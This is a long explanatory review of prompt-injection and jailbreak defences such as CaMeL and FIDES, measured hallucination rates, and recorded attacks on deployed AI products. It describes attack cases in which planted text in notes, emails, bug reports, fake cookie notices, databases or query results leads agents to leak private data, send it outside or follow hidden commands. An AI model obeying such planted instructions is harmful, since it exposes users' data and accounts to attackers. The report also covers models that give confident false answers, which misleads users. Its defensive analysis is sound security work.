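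Unlike the earlier fixes, strict filters therefore remove part of the model's useful function. A biology filter has to refuse some legitimate questions from biologists, because a dangerous question can have exactly the same wording.

### What a rising cost of attack shows

An attack that requires enough time or computing power can be as good as impossible. Anyone could read an encrypted message by trying every possible key, but with 2¹²⁸ keys nobody could finish, so cryptographers don't count this as a flaw. Nasr and colleagues point out that a defence offers no comparable protection if a cluster of computers can break it in a day. A criminal gang, let alone a government, could pay for seven hours of an expert's time or even spend several times $14,000.

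It may still deter most people. Suppose finding a universal jailbreak costs C, each use is worth v to the attacker, and the attacker can use it n times before the developer blocks it. The attack pays only if

n × v > C

A jailbreak that costs $14,000 works out to $14 per use if it lasts for 1,000 uses, but $1,400 per use if the developer blocks it after ten. Developers can therefore make misuse rarer by blocking jailbreaks sooner as well as by making them harder to find. According to AI Frontiers, companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but outside researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one.

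This has changed the outlook of at least one specialist, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on this kind of problem for a decade. Until recently he was fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. If developers keep maintaining these defences, jailbreaks for a few dangerous purposes might become rare on the best-protected models, much as spam became rare in most people's inboxes. But the protection so far covers only a narrow range of requests, and the cost of attack could fall again, because much of it is skilled labour, which AI can increasingly replace. *AutoDojo* predicts that its attack will become more effective as the model that writes it improves. Developers can use the same tools to find weaknesses first, as PIPETTE does.

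An attacker also doesn't have to break the strongest model. In July 2026, someone willing to settle for any of the four models that FAR.AI tested could break one for $58, and further improvements to Claude or GPT wouldn't have raised that price. Models that anyone can download are a harder problem, because whoever runs one can leave out the classifiers. Davies found them about 15 times easier to break than closed models. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months.

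## Experiments on limiting what a deceived model can do

Developers can also assume that some planted instruction will eventually get through, and build the rest of the system to limit the harm it does. This assumption is realistic. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. Security keys are designed on the same assumption that some deception will succeed, and they protect a user who has already fallen for a fake login page.

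These designs address only prompt injection. They don't stop jailbreaks, because they treat the user as trusted, and they don't stop a model from hallucinating.

### One task in CaMeL

The best-known design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two models connected by ordinary software. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send the budget to the client whose address is in Tuesday's meeting notes. Several people can edit the notes, so someone may have planted text in them.

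One model, the planner, receives Maria's request and a description of the available tools. It never sees the notes. It writes a short program, which might look like this:

```
notes   = read_file("Tuesday meeting notes")
address = reader("Find the client's email address", notes)
budget  = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program line by line. At the second line it calls the other model, the reader, which receives the notes but has no tools. The interpreter stores the reader's answer under the name "address" without showing it to the planner.

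Suppose somebody has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to delete Maria's files. The model that reads the notes may try to obey, but it can't delete anything, and no line of the program deletes files. It can only return something other than the client's address.

That could still be serious, because an attacker could insert their own address. The interpreter therefore tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, describes the tags as a record of where the value came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the value inherits its tags, and the interpreter checks them against a policy before it runs a tool. A policy might allow an email only if the recipient already has permission to read the attachment. An attacker's address would fail that check, and the interpreter would block the email or ask Maria to approve it.

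The real client may fail the check too, because the software can't distinguish an honest new recipient from a planted one. Maria may then have to answer the same question even when nobody has attacked her.

CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's simulated tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues, who cite these results from CaMeL's designers, add that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

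### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the core guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can take only the actions in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Planted text may affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a branch. The policies add a second layer of protection, whose strength depends on the rules people have written.

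*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an attack also succeeds if it corrupts a value the plan uses. A fixed plan alone doesn't meet this standard, because the reader can still return the wrong address.

The guarantee also doesn't make the agent's text true. If Maria asks for a summary of her email, a planted message could cause the summary to omit a complaint or include a false deadline, and she may act on it. Such attacks are explicitly outside CaMeL's scope. The interpreter can mark the summary as untrusted but cannot correct it.

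A plan can also accidentally give an attacker control over which tools the agent uses. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, one of which asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policy checks switched off, the planner sometimes wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. Two attacks succeeded this way. The planted text only selected among branches already in the plan, so control-flow integrity technically held.

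This problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a version of CaMeL whose plans have to cover every notice or error that might appear. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. They showed that a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could steer the agent down a legitimate branch of the plan to a malicious site. Policies help less here, because a click at the same point on the screen might log the user in or delete a file.

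### Other ways to restrict an agent

CaMeL is one of the more elaborate designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, all based on the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What an attacker can still do |
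|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get the wrong action chosen, if the attacker can write the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misjudged |
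| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads without tools | Change the values that the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change the values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence any step before the deletion |

The map-reduce pattern would suit the recruiting tool that scores CVs. If a separate model reads each CV and returns only a number, a candidate who hides text in their CV couldn't lower anyone else's score or make the system send an email. They might still raise their own score, which could lead the employer to interview the wrong person.

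David C recommends a simpler rule, which came out of an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to use Maria's payment tools, so a model that has read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to use them either. This applies the standard fix for Hardy's confused deputy to a model. The rule needs no special planner, but it is so strict that Maria's assistant couldn't even add a meeting to her calendar after reading one email from outside the company. CaMeL avoids this restriction by keeping the email away from the planner.

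Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), combines the two approaches. It gives every piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

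Unlike CaMeL's planner, the one in FIDES works step by step and receives trusted results as they arrive. The system replaces each untrusted result with a name such as "email 1". The planner can open one, but the system then treats all its later actions as based on untrusted text, and the policy blocks any that are consequential. In effect, the software applies the privilege rule automatically, and only if the planner opens an untrusted result.

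FIDES also lets very short answers reach the planner. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any it finds to her calendar. The planner can query a reader without tools about whether there is a request, and constrained decoding limits the answer to yes or no. One bit is too little to carry a planted instruction, so the policy can allow it into the planner's context. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the date and guests, and the planner passes them to the calendar without their contents entering its context. An attacker could still fill Maria's calendar with false meetings.

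Costa and colleagues counted 152 planted attacks in AgentDojo that succeeded against an unprotected agent. Against an agent using FIDES, 21 succeeded with the policy checks off and none with them on.

### Flaws in the implementations

A design's guarantee also depends on the software implementing it correctly. Garby and colleagues found several places where CaMeL's interpreter fails to pass on a tag. For example, a program might start by marking every customer as rich and then remove the mark from those with a low balance. A customer with a high balance keeps the original mark, which reveals private information but has no private tag. Computer scientists described this problem decades ago. The interpreter also treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer piece of text.

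Programmers can repair such mistakes. Garby and colleagues wrote their own system and proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that its labels follow the data correctly, even in programs that a model writes while the agent is running. The proof doesn't show that the initial labels are right.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different gap in systems where several agents work together. They gave separate copies of CaMeL to a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, and planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator treated the database's contents as untrusted but included them in a message to the messaging agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The messaging agent then sent private data about job applicants to an outside address, though each agent had kept to its own plan. The researchers' fix gives agents separate channels for instructions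 and data, much as a parameterised query keeps code separate from data.

The tests covered five models, with 949 attack cases each. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with separate copies of CaMeL and none with the repair. Two older models accounted for nearly all the successes. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the attacks were fixed. The repaired system's perfect result is more convincing because its design explains why the attacks failed.

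Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent security tools, warn that researchers have tested most systems of this kind only against fixed attacks. They wrote an adaptive attack on Progent, aimed at the model that writes and updates Progent's limits on an agent's actions. Attacks on a small open model succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time, so adapting it to Progent gave no advantage. The attack may just have been weak, since the one in *AutoDojo* got past Progent more often.

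### The cost in completed tasks

The main objection to all these designs is that people want agents to act on what they read. *APEX* (2026) points out that a defence therefore can't reject information merely because it is untrusted. If Maria asks her assistant to work through the to-do list in a colleague's email, the colleague's text has to determine what the assistant does.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks of this sort, involving shopping, software projects and daily life. In every task the agent has to change its plan along the way and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. Without a defence, agents using three commercial models completed 52 to 60 per cent of the tasks, and an agent using an open model completed 10 per cent. With CaMeL, none of the four models completed any tasks.

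That result is a worst case, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan handles badly and told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which is how CaMeL is supposed to deal with doubtful actions. But AgentDojo is too easy a test of fixed plans, since by their count only 6 of its 97 tasks require a new plan midway. The modest drop from 84 to 77 per cent is therefore weak evidence about open-ended work.

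With FIDES, the loss varies with the type of task. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. About 20 of the 97 tasks meet this test, which is looser than Li and colleagues'. The completion rates below are for GPT-4o with no attack.

| Setting | Tasks where the steps depend on what the agent reads | Completed, no defence | Completed, FIDES with policies |
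|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 5% | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10% | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 42.9% | 93.3% | 47.6% |

The largest losses are in banking and messaging, where such tasks are common. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. The loss in travel is due more to GPT-4o, which often made mistakes when handling data hidden from it. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

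Better models should therefore recover part of the loss. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered performance by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Agents that operate a screen lose more. Foerster and colleagues' version kept at best 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. A more capable planner can foresee more situations, but some tasks depend on content it isn't allowed to read, such as a to-do list.

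In Garby and colleagues' rerun, CaMeL also completed far fewer banking tasks with policy checks on. It blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but when nobody was attacking it completed only 37.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 67 to 71 per cent with the checks off. There were only 16 different tasks, so the true figure could be much higher or lower than 37.5 per cent. The result isn't directly comparable with the original 77 per cent, which covers all of AgentDojo and a different model.

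Their own system gives up a little security to recover some of the lost function. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, its planner can allow a particular piece of untrusted data to be used in a particular action. With GPT-5.2, the system completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attempts across three models, both on a task in which the user tells the agent to make whatever payment a file requests and the attacker replaces the file. Tracking the sources of data cannot distinguish the honest file from the forged one if the user has asked the agent to trust whatever file is there, a problem shared by an accounts clerk who receives a forged invoice.

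### Writing policies and approving requests

Someone has to decide which data to trust and what each tool may do with it. Costa and colleagues simplified this in their experiment by marking as untrusted any field that an AgentDojo attack used. A company can't know which fields future attacks will use, so it has to judge, for example, whether to trust the title of a calendar entry that an outside guest can edit. The guarantee fails if the company trusts a field that an attacker can edit, but marking too many fields as untrusted makes the agent stop repeatedly.

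Having a model write the rules saves work but introduces errors. Li and colleagues found that Progent struggled to assign the right permissions when an agent had many tools, and its mistakes built up until it had blocked nearly everything the agent needed. Agents using Progent completed between 3 and 25 per cent of the AgentDyn tasks.

When a policy blocks an action, the system can ask the user. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this makes the usual comparison unfair to restricted agents. A careful company wouldn't let an undefended agent send money or delete files unsupervised, so it would have a person approve each of those actions. They therefore counted how many approvals each design needed across AgentDojo, using the model o3-mini:

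| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Same agent with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia is the team's extension of FIDES. It gives the planner the policies so that the planner can look for a permitted way to do the task. It can also prompt the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action that follows from it. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions.

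By this measure, labels save work. But the study assumes that people always recognise and reject a harmful request. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that frequent prompts lead people to click "approve" without reading. Fewer prompts should help, but if the user misses a planted line near the end of an email, approving the whole email is riskier than approving one action.

### Use in products

Asking a person for approval is already common. Kolluri and colleagues report that GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, reads files without asking but by default requests approval before taking other kinds of action. Automatic tracking of where data came from is at an earlier stage. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers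 must switch on. According to Microsoft, most agents in use still rely on a warning in the prompt or a hand-written list of permitted actions.

In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports on a public software project. An attacker submits a report with a hidden request to post the project's passwords as a comment. The agent may be fooled into opening the password file, but the file's contents are labeled "private", so the software blocks the public comment or asks a person to approve it.

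This protection works only if a developer has labelled the password file. In the released version, data from any tool without a label counts as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label leaves a gap that may go unnoticed. Microsoft has asked users whether the software should treat unlabelled data as untrusted instead. A forgotten label would then tend to cause a visible malfunction.

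## Measurements of hallucination

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent. Within hours it had changed the figure to 2 per cent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). On 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published a rate of 51 per cent for the same model.

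Both figures could be right, because "hallucination" covers several measurements. A test can use everyday questions or obscure ones. The model may have to answer from memory or may be given documents. Test designers also decide whether "I don't know" counts as a failure, as a success or not at all.

Some of the lowest hallucination rates come from tests that supply the facts. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7 per cent on the company Vectara's leaderboard in October 2025, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. Vectara gave each model a short document to summarise and checked whether the summary added anything the document didn't support, so the model needed almost no knowledge of its own. When Vectara later switched to longer and harder documents, several leading models exceeded 10 per cent. On Artificial Analysis's test, where models answer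 from memory, the later Gemini 3 Flash reached 91 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*.

### How often models guess

AA-Omniscience is a test from Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name or a date. The model can't search for the answer and is instructed to respond only if it is confident.

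A second model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heat content of a kind of coal coke, to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partly correct, and 28.0 is incorrect. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

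This formula excludes the questions a model answered correctly and measures the share of the remaining questions to which the model gave a false answer.

A model with a hallucination rate of 59 per cent can still give mostly correct answers, because the rate covers only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and none partly correctly. At a rate of 59 per cent, it gives false answers to 236 of the other 400, so 28 per cent of its 836 answers are false. At a rate of 4 per cent, it gives 16 false answers, which is less than 3 per cent of its 616 answers.

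Even the 28 per cent would overstate the problem in ordinary use. Jackson and colleagues tried out their questions on leading models and kept a set hard enough to challenge them, while people ask chatbots many easier things.

Artificial Analysis published these rates in autumn 2026, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at maximum effort and Google's at high effort:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Published |
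|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 17 November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 28 October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 28 October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 28 October |

The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the other three from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The October article also gives 50 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI's newer model guesses more than its predecessor.

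A model can answer more questions correctly than another and still mislead its users more often. The company also publishes a net score, the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48. Together with its 50 per cent hallucination rate, that implies about 65 correct answers and 17 false ones per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Argon gives 48 correct answers and 2 false ones. A user who can't tell true answers from false ones would be misled about eight times as often by Opus.

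### Gains in knowledge and gains in abstention

These rates aren't comparable with older ones because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Following the trend over several generations of models requires the earlier questions. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | False answers per 100 questions |
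|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 92% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 8 |

The figures for the two older Gemini models come from two articles in The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* and *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Differences of a few points mean little, because a later version of the leaderboard put Gemini 3 Pro at 56 per cent correct instead of 53, and the models didn't all run at the same effort setting.

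False answers fell in both families, but for different reasons. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's models answered many more questions correctly but guessed at an even larger share of the rest, so false answers fell only because there were fewer questions left to guess at. GPT-6 Astra then answered slightly more questions correctly and guessed much less. If it had guessed at 92 per cent of the questions it didn't answer correctly, as its predecessor did, it would have given 34 false answers per 100 questions instead of 19. So of the 19-point fall from GPT-5.6 Sol, about 4 points came from knowledge and 15 from abstention. At Google, the whole improvement since Gemini 3 Pro came from abstention, because Argon answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

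GPT-6 Astra's two published rates differ partly because one divides false answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, instead of by all questions. But the model gave false answers to 19 per cent of all questions, which is still far above OpenAI's 2 per cent, so the two tests must also differ in their questions or conditions.

Models have improved a lot since Artificial Analysis introduced the test. In November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have had a net score of 0 and ranked fourth out of 36. By September 2026, the best net score on the original questions was 44.

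For a while, different models led on accuracy and on avoiding guesses. An Artificial Analysis leaderboard from earlier in 2026 listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate, with 57 per cent correct, and Grok 4.20 as the least likely to guess, with a guessing rate of 17 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon has since beaten both figures, with 58 per cent correct and a guessing rate of 11 per cent, on questions that are harder for most models.

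The change of questions affected some models far more than others. Argon's rate fell from 15 to 4 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly moved, from 51 to 50. Faulty questions in the older test may explain the difference. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked as hallucinating. A few such questions would make up a much larger share of the recorded errors for a cautious model than for one that guesses often. If that is the explanation, some of the hallucinations recorded for Argon on the older test were errors in the test, and rates of a few per cent are hard to interpret on any test whose answers haven't been carefully checked.

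Kalai and colleagues argued that models keep guessing because tests give no credit for abstaining. Such scoring has begun to change. Artificial Analysis's index, which ranks models on many abilities, now gives 10 per cent of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent to avoiding hallucination. It is too early to tell how much this influences developers. GPT-6.2 Astra rose to second place on the index even though it guessed more than GPT-6 Astra.

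### The cost of abstaining

On the older questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 50 per cent correct for Argon and 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Argon also gave about 11 fewer false answers per 100 questions, so the net scores were almost equal, at 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra.

Argon and GPT-6 Astra come out equal only because the net score subtracts one point for each false answer. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, a one-point penalty suits a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. For a user who wants the model to be at least 75 per cent sure, the formula gives a three-point penalty, and Argon would score about 28 and GPT-6 Astra about 6. With no penalty, as on most older tests, GPT-6 Astra would win by 63 to 50.

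Abstention may not explain all of the 13 missing answers, because Argon may know less. Its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is a closer comparison. Argon gave 5 fewer correct answers and 15 fewer false ones per 100 questions. If the two models know about the same amount, Argon lost one correct answer by abstaining for every three false ones it avoided.

The tradeoff between giving more correct answers and giving fewer false ones can vary. On the revised questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gave ten more correct answers per 100 than Argon and only two or three more false ones. A model that can answer more questions correctly has less need to abstain, and one that better predicts which of its answers are correct will withhold fewer correct ones.

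A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model is useful. Before the questions changed, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A company could advertise a similar rate by having its model decline nearly every question, but the model's share of correct answers would fall.

Abstention also matters less where mistakes are discovered quickly. Artificial Analysis accepts that in programming it can be useful for a model to try something that might not work. The programmer can run the code to see whether it does.

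### Inventions that a program can look up

Some hallucinations are claims that something exists, and a program can check those against a register. For example, models sometimes write code that relies on a software package nobody has ever made. Packages are ready-made code that programmers download from public registers such as PyPI, which serves the Python language.

In 2024 a team led by Joseph Spracklen at the University of Texas at San Antonio had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked whether the packages they named were listed in the package registries. On average, at least 5.2 per cent of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7 per cent of those named by open models didn't exist. All these models are now old, and current ones probably invent far fewer packages. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package also gets an error message at once and can look for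 another.

In the team's tests, retraining cut one open model's rate of hallucinated package names from about 16 per cent to under 3 per cent, but the retrained model wrote worse code. Checking names against the package register doesn't make the code worse, and a program can do it before anyone runs the code, whichever model wrote it.

However, an attacker can register a package name that a model has invented and put malicious code behind it. Many of these names recur. When the team repeated prompts that had produced an invented package, 43 per cent of the invented names came up in all ten repetitions. The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested the risk by registering an empty package under a name that models often invented. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

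Once an attacker has registered a package name that a model invented, a check that the package exists will let it through. A company can keep such packages out of its software by allowing only packages its own staff have approved. This rule also rejects many harmless packages, and the model could still choose an approved package that is wrong for the job.

In 2023 William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder checked 636 references that ChatGPT had supplied for short papers on a range of topics. With GPT-3.5, 55 per cent of the cited works were made up, compared with 18 per cent with GPT-4. Of GPT-4's real references, 24 per cent had substantial errors, such as a wrong date or volume number. Overall, about 62 per cent of GPT-4's references were real and free of substantial errors.

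A program that searches library catalogues could catch nearly all of the 38 bad references. It would also flag some real works that the catalogues don't list, which someone would have to check by hand. This kind of check doesn't require a better model, and it would work just as well on references that people invent. Lawyers still file invented citations in court, even though the means of catching them already exists.

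### False readings of real sources

A catalogue search can show that a cited article exists, but a person or a program has to read the article to check whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

This limits what developers can gain from retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question. Retrieval can supply obscure facts that a model would otherwise guess at, and the proof about facts that appear only once in the training text mostly does not apply when the passages contain the fact. But the search may return the wrong document, or the model may misread the passages it receives.

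In 2024, researchers at Stanford and Yale put about 200 questions to commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43 per cent of the questions. The retrieval tools did so on 17 to 33 per cent, though at least one supplier had advertised its linked citations as free of hallucination. The tools mostly cited real cases, but some answers misstated what a court had decided, for instance by presenting one side's argument as the ruling. Newer models misread sources less often, so the rates have probably fallen, but checking that a cited case exists still wouldn't catch these errors.

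Developers can use a second model to compare each statement with the source it cites. Another Stanford team built such a checker for medical answers and reported in 2025 that it agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors 88 per cent of the time. When the team applied it to GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of statements lacked support in the cited source, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

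Suppose a checker like this filters 1,000 statements from a model, of which 300 lack support, and is right 88 per cent of the time about both kinds. It removes 264 of the unsupported statements and misses 36. It also removes 84 of the 700 supported statements, or 12 per cent. Of the 652 statements that remain, 5.5 per cent are unsupported, down from 30 per cent. A second pass by the same checker would probably make many of the same mistakes.

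No exact rule can identify a hallucination about what a source means, so software that checks for one has to estimate, as a spam filter does. Developers can improve the estimate, but they can't rule out the error as they can with SQL injection. Greater accuracy also costs more. In the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, described on the page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a panel of three judges grades each piece of work, and any work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit. A law firm might pay for that much checking on an important contract, but a free chatbot that answers millions of questions a day is unlikely to get it.

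Checking one statement at a time also misses what a summary leaves out. Suppose a leaflet says that a medicine is safe for adults without kidney disease and should be taken with food. A summary that says only to take the medicine with food is true and fully supported by the leaflet, but a patient with kidney disease who relied on it could come to harm.

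## Failures recorded in deployed systems

Incident records can show that a failure harms people outside the laboratory, and what kind of harm it does. They rarely show how often it happens, because the number of recorded incidents depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × failure rate × share that somebody notices and reports

If a model's failure rate halves while people use it four times as much, the number of reported incidents doubles. It also doubles if people report twice as large a share of incidents and nothing else changes. As with MITRE's counts of software flaws, a rising total doesn't by itself show that the failure is becoming more common.

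### Thirty-six attacks on real products

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, analysed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, involving products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Assistant. They picked prominent cases instead of drawing a sample, so the collection can't show how common prompt injection is. It does show how far attacks can go. The paper divides an attack into seven stages:

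1. The attacker's text reaches the model.
2. The model does something that its training or instructions should have prevented.
3. The attack finds out which data and tools the model can reach.
4. It survives into later sessions, for example in the assistant's memory.
5. The attacker sends it new commands.
6. It spreads to other programs or users.
7. It does its damage, most often by stealing data.

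| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

No attack went through more than five stages. Attackers can skip stages, so an attack with more stages isn't always more harmful. A three-stage attack that copies a company's personnel files may be worse than a five-stage one that sends spam.

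Brodt and colleagues link the growing reach of these attacks to the wider permissions developers have given their products. A third of the cases in the latest period involved coding assistants, which can run programs and often have access to passwords. But the way the team chose its cases could also explain some of the trend. In 2023 a researcher could attract attention by getting a chatbot to repeat hidden text. By 2025 that was no longer new, so the prominent cases would probably have become more elaborate even if typical attacks had not.

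Most of the cases the paper describes in detail are demonstrations by researchers. The paper dates the first real financial loss to November 2024, when somebody talked an AI agent called Freysa into handing over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Even that case was unusual because Freysa was a public game in which players paid to try to win the money. The winner also wrote to the agent directly rather than planting anything in material it read.

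### Who plants prompts in practice

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four more demonstrations by separate research teams within about ten days in July 2026. In one, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could get Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, to read a user's email, documents and calendar, because the assistant did not check that a click had really come from the user. This is an ordinary software mistake, which Anthropic could fix without making the model harder to deceive.

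Evidence of malicious use is thinner. Google searched an archive of the public web for planted prompts, and most of those it found seemed to be experiments or pranks by website owners. Detections of malicious prompts rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but the prompts remained unsophisticated. The search could not have found prompts in private email or on the major social media sites, which the archive leaves out.

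The security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. Neither company saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August, criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection.

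These findings concern attempted attacks, and a planted prompt does harm only if an agent reads it, follows it and has access to something valuable. Successful thefts may also go unrecorded, because a deceived agent uses the victim's own permissions and its actions can look normal.

Besides researchers and criminals, job applicants plant prompts to get interviews, and in December 2026 Alibaba Cloud admitted using them on its own customers. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer's routine queries came back with text telling his AI agent to send the company his login name, email address, IP address and the agent's own instructions. The company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It promised to stop sending countermeasures as prompts and to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use.

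The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that anyone else's agent did. He had reason to look because his queries had stopped working. If they had returned the right answers along with the planted text, he might never have noticed.

### Invented citations in court

The best public record of harm from hallucination covers court cases, because judges have to explain their decisions in writing and the opposing side has an incentive to look for mistakes. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, began a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions in which a court discussed suspected but unconfirmed AI use.

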